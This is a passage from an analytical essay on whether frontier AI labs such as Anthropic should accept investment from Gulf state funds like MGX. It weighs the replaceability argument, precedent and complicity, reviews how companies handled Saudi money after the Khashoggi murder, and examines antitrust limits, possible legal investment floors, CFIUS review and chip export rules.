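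Kaplan's argument closely resembles the one Amodei made about Gulf money, but the reasons Kaplan gave concern competitors, not investors. Anthropic was also not desperate for capital, since it closed a funding round that same month that raised three times its original target. Competition for customers, staff and technical leadership could have produced the decision without any pressure from investors.

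Funding may still have made a pause harder to consider. The $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes over the twelve months from autumn 2026 is about $194 million a day. If it paused new models, it would still earn income from existing ones, but customers might move to rivals' newer models while those payments remained due. Raising money to reserve computing power years ahead therefore makes any later pause more expensive for a lab. This is an inference from the accounts, and Anthropic has not said that this played a part.

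According to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*, Altman said in autumn 2026 that OpenAI would not list its shares until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models, because listing before then might push it to put investors' expectations first. He was warning about a future risk, and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. It was raising money at the time from private investors, who expect a return too.

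## Whether one lab's refusal changes anything

A lab that could easily afford to turn down a state fund might still take the money, reasoning that the fund would otherwise invest in another lab. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument, and Amodei hinted at it in his leaked memo.

### The replaceability argument

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Glover treats "if I don't, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single person's choice doesn't matter. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist with poor health and small children who needs work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their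 consequences, has to tell George to accept.

Applied to a lab, the argument runs as follows:

1. Taking a state fund's money is wrong only if it leaves the world worse off than refusing would.
2. If this lab refuses, the fund will invest in a rival.
3. The state then gains as much wealth and influence as before, through a company that may be less careful.
4. So this lab does nothing wrong by accepting, and may even do some good.

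Williams rejects the first step. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, Glover accepts that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but thinks people often claim to make no difference when they do.

### How much of the harm a rival would replace

Anthropic doesn't keep MGX's money away from a less careful lab by accepting it, because MGX can invest in several labs at once. George's case is different because his laboratory has only one post to fill, so by taking it he keeps out a keener candidate.

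A fund also can't easily replace influence over one lab with influence over another. If Anthropic turns it away, the fund may gain more influence over OpenAI, but it gains none over Anthropic. If both labs accept, it has some influence over both.

Nor would the fund necessarily earn as much elsewhere. Suppose that MGX had a further $1 billion to invest in early 2026. The calculation below takes out the cash that later investors added to Anthropic, and ignores shares issued for other reasons:

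In Anthropic's February round: $1 billion × (900 ÷ 380) × (1,395 ÷ 965) = about $3.4 billion at the November listing.

In OpenAI's March round: $1 billion × (1,250 ÷ 852) = at most $1.5 billion at its November valuation.

By this measure, Anthropic's acceptance would have made the fund nearly $2 billion richer than OpenAI's. Nobody could have known that in February, and the result might be the opposite in a different year. But a fund that asks to buy shares in a lab presumably expects them to do better than its next choice, so a refusal usually costs it something.

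Money that hardly changes a government's budget can still pay for spying on a particular dissident. Two billion dollars is a small sum to Abu Dhabi, but concluding that the loss is pointless would be what Glover calls a size illusion. A donation to famine relief may save someone's life even though it won't end the famine.

Many companies may also each do harm too small to measure. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have 100 beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet together the bandits eat all the lunches, and Glover holds each of them responsible for one whole lunch. The respectability that an autocratic state gains from its investments may build up in the same way. This doesn't defeat the replaceability argument, because the villagers would be just as hungry if another bandit replaced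 one who stayed home.

### Setting an example

A company that accepts disputed money makes it easier for the next one to do so. Glover describes spirals, in which a small act has larger effects later. For example, a party that loses votes looks less worth voting for, and so loses more.

Williams doubted that George's choice would set much of a precedent, because George isn't a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds. A frontier lab is much more visible than George, and reporters around the world covered Amodei's message. Williams's second reason applies better, since OpenAI and xAI had already decided to take Gulf money. Anthropic's example was more likely to influence younger companies, or lawmakers who wondered whether anyone in the industry still objected.

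Every lab can make the replaceability argument at the same time. If a fund wants to make one deal and only two labs would accept it, each can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing. But if both refused, the fund would have no deal.

### Complicity

Williams argues that the utilitarian answer leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". George would be making weapons himself, whatever another chemist might have done. On this view, a lab that sells shares to a repressive government is responsible for that sale, even if a rival would have sold shares to the same government.

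A defender of the lab can reply that a refusal which helps nobody is squeamishness, since the lab's leaders avoid taking part in a wrong while a worse company pulls ahead. Williams thought this objection powerful, but only for someone who already sees the case as a utilitarian does. A better reply is that selling shares is further from the wrong than George's research would be. A lab that ran a surveillance system for the government would be much closer to George's position. Complicity therefore counts against taking the money, but it seems too weak a reason to settle the matter if refusing would do serious harm.

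### Wanting a ban and doing the thing anyway

Amodei also claimed in the memo that it is consistent for a company to argue that nobody should be allowed to do something, and then reluctantly do it once the ban has failed and everyone else is doing it. The payoffs of a race to the bottom support his claim, since each lab is better off with a ban but, without one, still does best by taking the money.

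Someone who supports higher taxes but pays only what the law requires is in a similar position. She isn't contradicting herself, because the hospitals she wants can only be built if everyone contributes. Paying extra on her own wouldn't build one, and it would leave her poorer than neighbours who paid nothing extra.

This defence works when the reason for a ban depends on what other people do, but not when the reason applies to each act by itself. A slaveholder who campaigned for abolition couldn't excuse himself by pointing out that slavery was still legal. Both kinds of reason apply to labs' deals with Gulf funds. The competitive disadvantage that Amodei feared disappears if rivals refuse as well, but each deal enriches dictators whatever the other labs do, which he admitted was a real downside. He was consistent in deciding that the advantages outweighed this downside, but that doesn't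 show he weighed them correctly.

Dario Amodei hardly needed the argument that one lab's refusal changes little to defend selling Anthropic shares to Gulf investors, because the ban he had wanted was on data centres in the region. The argument would matter more if Anthropic built a data centre there.

An advocate can be consistent and still lose credibility. Lawmakers can't see a chief executive's motives, so they look at what he gives up. A taxpayer who asks for a law that would cost her money can answer people who doubt her sincerity. Amodei could give the same answer if he asked for limits on investors, but his public proposals contain none. His arguments about authoritarian governments may be as sound as before, but people who have to take them partly on trust have less reason to believe them.

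### Saudi money after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi

In October 2018 Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist and critic of the government, in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. The CIA concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had directed the killers, which he denies. Technology companies then had to decide what to do about Saudi investment, and no law required them all to make the same choice.

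Endeavor, a Hollywood talent company, returned $400 million to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi. It had sold the fund a stake of less than 10% the spring before the murder, according to The Art Newspaper, and had soon spent the cash on its debts, so it had to raise money elsewhere to repay the fund. No other company was known to have returned Saudi money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Endeavor returns Saudi investment money after Jamal Khashoggi murder* (2019). Returning it was a little easier for Endeavor, which had taken less than some others and wasn't publicly traded. Its objection also had limits. Fightful's *Endeavor CEO Ari Emanuel Explains Why He Returned $400 Million* reports that its chief executive, Ari Emanuel, later answered "No" when asked whether he had a moral position on Saudi funding of the golf tour LIV.

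Some people turned down future dealings. Richard Branson suspended talks about a Saudi investment in Virgin's space companies, and Sam Altman suspended his role on the board of Neom, the planned Saudi desert city. According to CNN's *Silicon Valley startups are still taking Saudi cash* (2018), Elon Musk said he wouldn't take the sovereign wealth fund's money, weeks after suggesting the fund might help him take Tesla private.

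Many other companies and executives continued to do business with Saudi Arabia after Jamal Khashoggi's murder. Uber kept the $3.5 billion it had accepted in 2016, and the Saudi fund's governor stayed on its board. Zume, which made pizza with robots, received $375 million on 17 October 2018, about two weeks after the murder. The money reportedly came from SoftBank's Vision Fund, to which the Saudi government had contributed $45 billion of $93 billion. *Saudi Arabia and Travis Kalanick, Together Again* (Aspan, 2019) reports that Kalanick, Uber's former chief, finalised a $400 million Saudi investment in his new company in January 2019. Many of the executives who had boycotted the crown prince's investment conference in 2018 attended it a year later.

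Open enthusiasm for Saudi money took longer to return. In 2023 a Saudi state investor listed almost 40 venture capital and growth funds that it backed, including Andreessen Horowitz (Gordon, 2023, *Saudi Arabia reveals investments in VC firms like Andreessen Horowitz*). That spring the firm's two founders spoke at a Saudi-backed conference in Miami. Portside's *How Saudi Money Returned to Silicon Valley* reports that by then Saudi Arabia had put at least $11 billion into American start-ups in two years. In 2024 a venture capitalist said "The Khashoggi era is over" in a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Musk's refusal didn't last either. By June 2026 xAI's shareholders included Humain, which the Public Investment Fund backs.

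The public refusals of Saudi money mostly lasted between one and five years, and much of the money kept flowing during them. This partly supports the replaceability argument, since Saudi Arabia had no trouble finding other companies to invest in. But investors hid their Saudi ties for years, which suggests that they feared disapproval. That fear faded as prominent firms stopped hiding their ties, which is what we would expect if each company that accepts the money makes accepting it more normal. The US government also encouraged the return to Saudi money, hoping to draw the region away from China, so the example of other firms was not the only cause. At least one later refusal, Anthropic's in 2024, may still stand.

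### Whether labs could refuse together

Labs could voluntarily agree to refuse together. But if they are tempted to break the agreement, it needs penalties, and a court won't enforce those if the agreement is illegal.

Labs would also struggle to check on one another, because state money often arrives through other investors. A lab could have turned away the Saudi fund in 2018 and still taken money from the Vision Fund, which got almost half its money from Saudi Arabia. Venture capital firms usually don't discuss who supplies their money.

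Companies outside the pact pose another problem. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that labs in democratic countries jointly slow the development of frontier AI, China Daily called the idea a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Outsiders would gain even more from a pact on investors, because they could take the rejected money, and a fund that all the leading labs had turned away might offer a newcomer generous terms.

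The pact could also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without hearing any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to four ways labs might pause development. The table adds a rough equivalent for refusing investors.

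| How labs act | Antitrust risk for a pause | Equivalent for investors |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | Low | Each lab publishes its own policy |
| They sign an agreement | High | They jointly promise to refuse certain funds |
| Each hires the same auditor and obeys its findings | Significant, but arguable | One outside body decides which funds they all refuse |
| A law requires it | None | A statute bars the funds |

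An agreed pause directly limits what labs produce, while a joint refusal of an investor is a boycott, and courts don't condemn every boycott automatically. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi as political expression. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together stopped taking poor defendants' cases until the city paid them more. The lawyers had a good cause, but they stood to gain money from the boycott.

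Labs that agreed to refuse a fund over human rights would look more like the civil rights campaigners, unless the pact also hurt their competitors. In November 2026, such a pact would have cost Anthropic almost nothing and OpenAI several billion dollars. A judge might well ask whether Anthropic was defending dissidents or cutting off a rival's funding. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, even a compelling safety reason is unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production.

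Labs might be sued over an alleged agreement even if they never signed one. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business that includes the former xAI, over the proposed slowdown. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs don't object to a lab deciding on its own to slow down. These are only allegations, but a lab that announced it would refuse Gulf money if its rivals did the same could face a similar claim.

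Congress could grant an antitrust exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Two senators have proposed a narrow exemption that would let labs share information about threats such as cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. It wouldn't cover an agreement about whose money to take.

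## What a floor on investment sources would contain and what the law does now

A floor on investment sources is a binding rule on which investors a frontier lab may accept, or on what terms, with a penalty for labs that break it. Setting the floor by law is the only way labs could refuse an investor together without antitrust risk. Legislators would have to define the restricted investors precisely enough for a lawyer to apply the definitions to a list of shareholders. The United States has no such rule for AI labs. Its government can block or restrict a foreign stake in a lab, but only one deal at a time and only on national security grounds.

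### What the rule has to define

Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger companies. If a floor applied only to the labs themselves, a barred fund could buy shares in Alphabet or SpaceX instead. If it applied to parent companies too, it would reach Norway's state fund, which owns shares in Alphabet and Meta and which few people worry about.

A floor that covered only share purchases would still let a barred fund lend to a lab, or pay for a data centre and rent it to the lab. MGX already invests in data centres.

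A law could exempt the shares that state funds already own, which would reward the labs that took the money early, or it could force a sale. MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic after the first day's trading. A forced sale near that price would turn the gain into cash, and Anthropic would keep the money it had raised. A floor imposed after state funds have invested therefore does little to stop them profiting, although it can still end their influence.

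### Five designs and their effect on MGX

The simplest floor is a list of countries whose governments may not invest. American technology rules already single out adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but a floor that copied them would have let the UAE's MGX buy every share it owns. A list based on political freedom would have kept MGX out of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, since Freedom House gives the UAE 18 points out of 100. If the law admitted only countries that Freedom House rates "free", it would also have excluded Singapore's GIC, which led Anthropic's February 2026 round.

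A cap would limit how much of a lab a state may own. MGX owns at least 1% of Anthropic, and all the state funds in OpenAI's March 2026 round together bought only about 1% of that company, so a 5% cap would probably have changed nothing. The effect of a lower cap could depend on whether the law combined the stakes of funds that belong to the same government. ATIC, the Abu Dhabi company that bought about 3% of Anthropic in 2024, would still own about 2% after later share issues if it never sold. Under a 2.5% cap, ATIC and MGX might each comply while Abu Dhabi's combined stake exceeded the limit. A cap would limit a state's control over a lab more than its financial gain, since even 1% of Anthropic is worth more than $10 billion.

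Under a fitness test, a regulator would examine each investor's owners, managers and record, as casino regulators do. MGX would probably pass a test limited to American national security, because Washington treats the UAE as a partner. Under a test of character, the regulator would have to consider Citizen Lab's research linking MGX's chairman to the hacking of dissidents. Fitness tests let regulators distinguish a bad fund from a better one in the same country, but they also give officials a lot of discretion. An administration that wants Gulf investment could approve everyone, and one that is angry with a lab, as the Trump administration was with Anthropic in 2026, could hold up its funding.

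A disclosure rule would make labs publish the size and rights of each large stake, and the people or governments behind it, without barring any investor. It would show how much of each lab MGX owns and, if it also covered the backers of funds, who the outside investors in MGX's $49 billion fund are. Disclosure helps most when labs would refuse an investor if they could see their rivals doing the same. American policy has moved toward less reporting of ownership. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a law that had required many of them to report their owners to the government.

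Finally, a law could let anyone invest but forbid board seats, access to private technical information, vetoes and side agreements about data centres. Nobody has reported that MGX holds a board seat at Anthropic or OpenAI, so under such a law it would probably have kept its shares and lost only whatever private rights it had negotiated. The law would turn Amodei's wish for "purely financial" investments into a legal requirement. It would not stop investors from profiting, and it would do little to limit their soft power, which doesn't depend on a contract.

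Amodei asked for none of these in his 2026 proposals. Others have suggested changes that would move the United States closer to vetting or disclosure, but for foreign investment in general. Swift and Soh (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* for more transparency and a wider jurisdiction for American reviews. The White House's science and technology strategy of August 2026 also favours expanding the government's power to review deals in critical technologies, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

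### How CFIUS reviews a foreign stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) began in 1975 as a group of officials who monitored foreign investment. It now consists of nine departments and White House offices, and the Treasury chairs it. It can refer a deal to the president, who can block it.

CFIUS can review any foreign purchase that gives the buyer control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, and there is no fixed ownership threshold. Since the 2018 law, CFIUS can also review some foreign stakes that don't give control, but only in businesses that work with critical technologies, run certain critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data about Americans.

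A frontier lab doesn't count as sensitive just because its models are powerful. The legal definition of critical technologies mainly covers goods and know-how on the government's export licence lists. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful closed AI models to one of those lists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. That entry would probably have made every frontier lab a critical technology business, but the department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it deleted the entry in November 2026. A lab may still qualify as sensitive in other ways, such as by holding controlled chip designs or health data on more than a million people.

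Even in a sensitive business, CFIUS has power over a stake without control only if the investor gets access to private technical information, a board seat as a member or observer, the right to nominate someone to the board, or a say in important decisions beyond voting its shares. It has no power over purchases by passive funds, which get none of these.

Filing is voluntary for most deals but mandatory for two groups. An investor that gains control or one of the listed rights must file if the business's technology would need a licence for export to that investor. A fund must file if a foreign government owns at least 49% of it and it is buying at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. CFIUS can waive this second requirement for a fund that proves its government doesn't direct its investments, but it reported granting no waivers in 2025.

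The 25% threshold is far above anything a state fund has bought in a frontier lab. At Anthropic, the shares on sale to the public carry 49.9% of the votes on most matters, so a fund would need this fraction of them:

25% ÷ 49.9% = 50.1%

A government could therefore buy almost half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares before this rule required it to file.

Investors that file can send either a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. If doubts remain, CFIUS can investigate for up to 45 more days and add another 15 in extraordinary cases. The president then has 15 days to decide. Parties who need longer usually withdraw the notice and file it again.

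CFIUS can attach conditions instead of asking for a ban. In 2025 it required some companies to withhold technical information from the foreign owner, separate their computer networks, keep facilities in the United States or accept a security officer approved by the government. It can also require its approval before the investor buys more shares. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) notes that the latest annual report mentions proxy agreements for the first time. Under these agreements, a person acceptable to CFIUS exercises the investor's governance rights, and the investor keeps only the financial return. The government can therefore already impose a floor on terms in individual cases, but only for stakes that it may review.

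### What CFIUS did in 2025

The annual report for 2025 counts 347 filings, of which 140 were declarations and 207 were notices.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations cleared | 92 |
| Declarations answered with a request for a full notice | 36 |
| Notices that went to investigation | 114 |
| Notices cleared with conditions | 15 |
| Notices withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
| Notices withdrawn and the deal abandoned | 10 |
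| Notices that ended in a presidential ban | 2 |

Seven of the ten abandoned deals failed over national security and three for commercial reasons. Over the past five years, CFIUS has approved more than 90% of the deals it reviewed, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026).

Emirati investors are among its most frequent filers. The next table counts filings by the investor's home country, and counts a deal again if the parties withdrew and refiled it.

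| Home country | Notices, 2025 | Declarations, 2025 | Filings about critical technology companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33 | 5 | 8 |
| Japan | 23 | 18 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Singapore | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Qatar | 0 | 1 | 1 |

CFIUS keeps filings confidential, even the fact that a company has filed, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever examined MGX's stakes in the labs. The Qatar Investment Authority bought into both Anthropic and xAI in September 2025, but the figures for that year include only one filing by Qatari investors, so at least one of the purchases seems to have gone ahead without a review in 2025. The fund could have filed in 2026, or through a company registered elsewhere, but the simplest explanation is that a small stake without special rights needed no filing.

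CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody reported. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, examined 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. The president can order a buyer to sell years after a deal closes. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American business it had bought in 2020, and the Justice Department later sued to enforce the order.

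A state fund worried about this could file voluntarily or give up the rights that bring a stake under review. Gulf funds would lose little by giving up those rights, since Anthropic stakes without a board seat rose in value just as fast.

The factors that the law lists for CFIUS include a country's record on weapons proliferation and its cooperation against terrorism, but not its record on human rights, such as its treatment of dissidents. The law lets the president add factors, so a future president could tell CFIUS to consider an investor's record of surveillance, as long as the purpose was still to protect American security.

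### Easier for allies, harder for adversaries

American policy since 2025 has made Gulf investment easier. In February 2025 the White House issued the America First Investment Policy, which calls for restricting adversary countries' investment in strategic industries and creating a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries. To use the fast track, investors must keep a "verifiable distance" from the adversaries. The policy also welcomes passive investment from all countries. Abu Dhabi's G42 had already met a similar condition by cutting its Chinese ties before Microsoft invested in it in April 2024.

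The fast track is the Known Investor Program, under which the Treasury would vet frequent investors before they have a deal to file. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Treasury began a pilot in 2025 with a few investors whose names are secret. The Treasury asked for public comments in February 2026. Mondaq's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program And Requests Public Input* (2026) lists the proposed conditions. An investor must have submitted at least three deals in the past three years and expect to submit another within a year. It must also describe its structure, its frequent co-investors and the outside investors in its funds. Ties to foreign adversaries can disqualify it.

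The programme had not opened by autumn 2026. In September, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the Treasury expected to start it in 2027. Covington found that the pilot had taken up a lot of participants' time without making reviews noticeably faster or more predictable. Emirati investors made 76 filings between 2023 and 2025, so some of them should easily meet the requirement for past deals. It is not public whether MGX is in the pilot.

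CFIUS has also become more lenient about some conditions. Covington reports that the Justice Department, which usually leads reviews involving personal data, imposed conditions in 14% of its cases in the 2025 fiscal year, less than half its average over the previous five years. The department had become less insistent on conditions where no party had close ties to China or another country of concern.

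The European Union's 2019 regulation let each member state decide whether to screen foreign investment at all, so an investor could enter the EU through a country with no controls. In December 2025 the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on a revised regulation that requires every member state to screen investments in certain sectors, including AI. It also covers purchases by European companies that foreign investors control. This sets a floor on how much scrutiny governments must apply. Each state still decides its own cases on grounds of security and public order, so France could approve an MGX investment in Mistral that another country would refuse.

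### American money in Chinese AI

The US government bans some outbound investment based on the country receiving it. According to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), President Biden ordered limits on investment in Chinese technology in August 2023, and the rules took effect in January 2025. They prohibit Americans from funding some Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies and require Americans to report investments in others. The Treasury received around 100 reports in about 21 months.

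Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a stricter version, with comments due on 7 December. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, calls the proposal's prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for this administration. The proposal covers Russia and North Korea as well as China, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

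These rules show that a government can define an AI company, name the countries concerned and make investors check before they sign. Congress's reasons for the 2025 law included human rights abuses and surveillance states, as well as the modernisation of adversaries' armies. Congress has therefore accepted a moral reason for controlling where American money goes, but the law on foreign money coming in contains no equivalent. The outbound law is a weaker precedent for limiting Gulf investment than it looks, because it applies only to adversaries, while a floor that excluded MGX would restrict an investor from a partner country.

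### The rule on chips and data centres

The American rule closest to the one Anthropic wanted for the Gulf concerned chips. The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last week, in January 2025. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with easy terms for 18 close allies and limits on quantity for most other countries, including the Gulf states. Large American cloud companies could get a general permit if they kept at least half their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group. These terms allowed a company to build a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but not to put much of its computing power there.

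The rule never took full effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). That same month, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. Older controls still required exporters to get licences for about 40 countries (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). The government could then approve large projects one at a time, which gave each company a reason to ask for its own deal.

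The replacement rule came in November 2026 and mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre, wherever it is, that gives these companies more computing power than about 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with some exceptions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes the UAE among these countries, with an exception for deals in which the government has preapproved every party.

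The new rule sets no limit on how much computing power a company may place in the Gulf, whereas the older one would have slowed every lab that wanted to build there. An Abu Dhabi data centre can now grow as large as its licences allow, provided that its customers aren't Chinese.

### State money inside other funds

Anyone drafting a floor has to decide whether it should cover only the investor or also the people who supplied the investor's money. Venture capital and private equity firms raise their funds from outside investors, called limited partners, who normally have no say in what the fund buys. The firm's managers make those decisions through a company called the general partner.

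American rules mostly depend on who controls an investment. When CFIUS applies the 49% test to a fund, it counts a foreign government's share of the general partner, not its share of the fund's money. Saudi Arabia supplied 48% of the money in SoftBank's Vision Fund, but could have supplied 90% without triggering the test, because SoftBank ran the fund. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent interference, but less sense if it is to stop autocrats from getting richer, since limited partners receive most of a fund's profits.

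A floor aimed at enrichment would have to count the money. Suppose that a fund owns 5% of a lab and a barred government supplied 48% of the fund:

48% × 5% = 2.4% of the lab

A law could forbid any such indirect share, or only shares above a limit. A complete ban would force labs to refuse many large venture funds, including some in which a Gulf state holds a fraction of a percent. A government could stay under a generous limit in each fund by spreading its money across several, so any limit has to apply to its combined share across all funds.

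Labs would also need to know who is behind the venture firms that invest in them, and those firms rarely name their backers. The new chip rule contains a possible remedy. Exporters must obtain information about who owns and controls a data centre's customers, and if the data centre won't provide enough of it, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. A floor could similarly bar any fund that won't identify its backers. MGX's own fund would pose the reverse problem, since it mixes Abu Dhabi's money with that of outside institutions, some of them in North America. A ban would affect those institutions too, unless they moved to a different fund.

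### Public listing

Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, MGX has been able to add to its stake at any time by buying from other shareholders. Once a lab is listed, its promise to refuse an investor covers only new shares it sells privately.

Listing improves disclosure but leaves gaps. An investor with more than 5% of a class of voting shares must report the stake publicly, and large investment managers that trade in the United States must publish their American shareholdings every quarter. MGX has announced its gain on Anthropic but not the size of its stake, which suggests that the stake was below 5% when the company listed. At Anthropic's valuation, a stake below 5% can still be worth tens of billions of dollars. A fund can also earn the return on shares without owning any, through a contract with a bank.

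CFIUS rarely has a role when foreign investors buy small stakes on a stock exchange. Under CFIUS rules, an investor that buys 10% or less of the voting shares purely as an investment doesn't gain control, and buying on an exchange brings no private information or board seat. The limits on American investment in China have a similar gap, since current regulations exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares.

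A floor could still work after a listing if it applied to shareholders instead of the lab. American airlines are listed companies, but federal law requires US citizens to control at least 75% of their votes. Some airlines keep a register of foreign holders and suspend the votes of any shares above the limit. A similar law for AI labs could remove a barred state fund's votes or require it to sell its shares by a certain date. Removing its votes would have little effect at Anthropic, where the founders already outvote everyone else. Only a forced sale or a ban on buying would stop the fund from profiting as the lab grows.

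## Whether a floor would stop the race

A law could reach a lab's shareholders both before and after it lists. Whether such a law would end the competition for Gulf money depends on an argument in five steps:

1. When a lab sells shares to a repressive government's fund, most of the harm falls on people outside the lab.
2. One lab's refusal prevents only part of that harm and may leave the lab with less money than its rivals.
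3. Some labs that would rather refuse therefore accept.
4. A rule that binds every lab removes the advantage of accepting.
5. Reluctant labs can then refuse without falling behind, and the harm shrinks.

The first three steps describe the present. They fit Anthropic's decision in 2025 much better than its later funding rounds. The last two steps predict the effects of a law that nobody has passed, and most objections are to those two steps.

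Step five also guarantees less than it seems to. Even if the labs kept their relative positions, together they would have less money and buy fewer chips. People who want American labs to stay far ahead of China see this as a loss, while those who think the labs are moving too fast see it as a benefit, and some of the latter may support a floor mainly for that reason.

### Where the barred money would go

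A fund barred from investing in American labs could invest in Chinese ones instead. People who favour close ties with the Gulf put great weight on this danger. They argue that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have made AI a national priority and will spend their oil money on it whether or not Americans accept it. They also argue that the Gulf has the capital, electric power and places to build quickly that American companies are short of. If the United States turns the Gulf states away, they expect China to fill the gap and Washington to lose its say over how the region uses AI. If it works with the Gulf states, it can attach conditions, such as strict security for data centres and distance from China.

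Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that since 2025 the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and Qatar has pledged $1.2 trillion. She warns that some of the money may never arrive. She also concludes that America's welcome for foreign money "reflects less financial necessity than political choice", so the country could be more selective.

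Gulf governments already invest in both American and Chinese technology. Saudi state funds have invested in Chinese AI companies and in Dahua, a surveillance equipment maker under American sanctions. G42 gave up its Chinese holdings to please Washington, but they reportedly went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. This partly supports the objection that limits would send Gulf money to China, since these investors clearly have other places to invest, but it also weakens the objection, because accepting Gulf money has not kept that money out of China.

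The UAE most wanted access to advanced chips from the United States, and a floor on lab shares would still allow their sale, so Washington would keep its main means of persuasion. A barred fund could also buy chipmakers' shares, American data centres or a stake in a European lab such as Mistral. MGX already plans to put most of its portfolio into American projects, so only some of the barred money would go to Chinese labs.

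A simple calculation shows how much would have to go there for the floor to do more harm than good. Suppose that a dollar in a Chinese lab does *k* times as much harm as a dollar in an American one, that a fraction *f* of the barred dollars goes to Chinese labs, and that the rest goes somewhere harmless:

Harm per dollar without the floor: 1

Harm per dollar with the floor: *f* × *k*

The floor helps if *f* × *k* is below 1, where *f* is the share of the money that moves to China and *k* is how many times worse it is for a Chinese lab to get that money than for the original lab to get it. If a tenth of the money moves, the floor backfires only if *k* is above ten. If half moves, it backfires if *k* is above two. Nobody has measured either number for AI, though older rules on bribery and bank capital give some idea of how much business moves away from a floor.

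Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against the related claim that a country must drop its safety rules to stay ahead in AI. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in the thirteen months to early 2025, so a lead gained by dropping a rule soon disappears. The same reasoning would apply to a lead gained with Gulf money, but it will not convince people who think a lead of a few months matters, such as those who expect AI to become decisive very suddenly.

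Abiri also argues that investment flows towards regulated markets. That may be true of clear safety rules, which reassure investors, but it is a poor basis for predicting the effect of rules that exclude some of them. The research surveyed by Paine and colleagues found that the 2018 expansion of American foreign investment reviews reduced the supply of capital.

### Who would bear the cost

A limit on outside investors doesn't affect a lab that doesn't need them, so a floor would handicap OpenAI and younger independent labs in competition with Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic, now that it is listed, would be handicapped less than OpenAI and the younger labs but more than Google DeepMind and Meta.

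The handicap would be greatest when money is scarce, as it was for OpenAI in autumn 2026. A company that doesn't need Gulf money could support the rule to weaken its rivals while giving up little itself.

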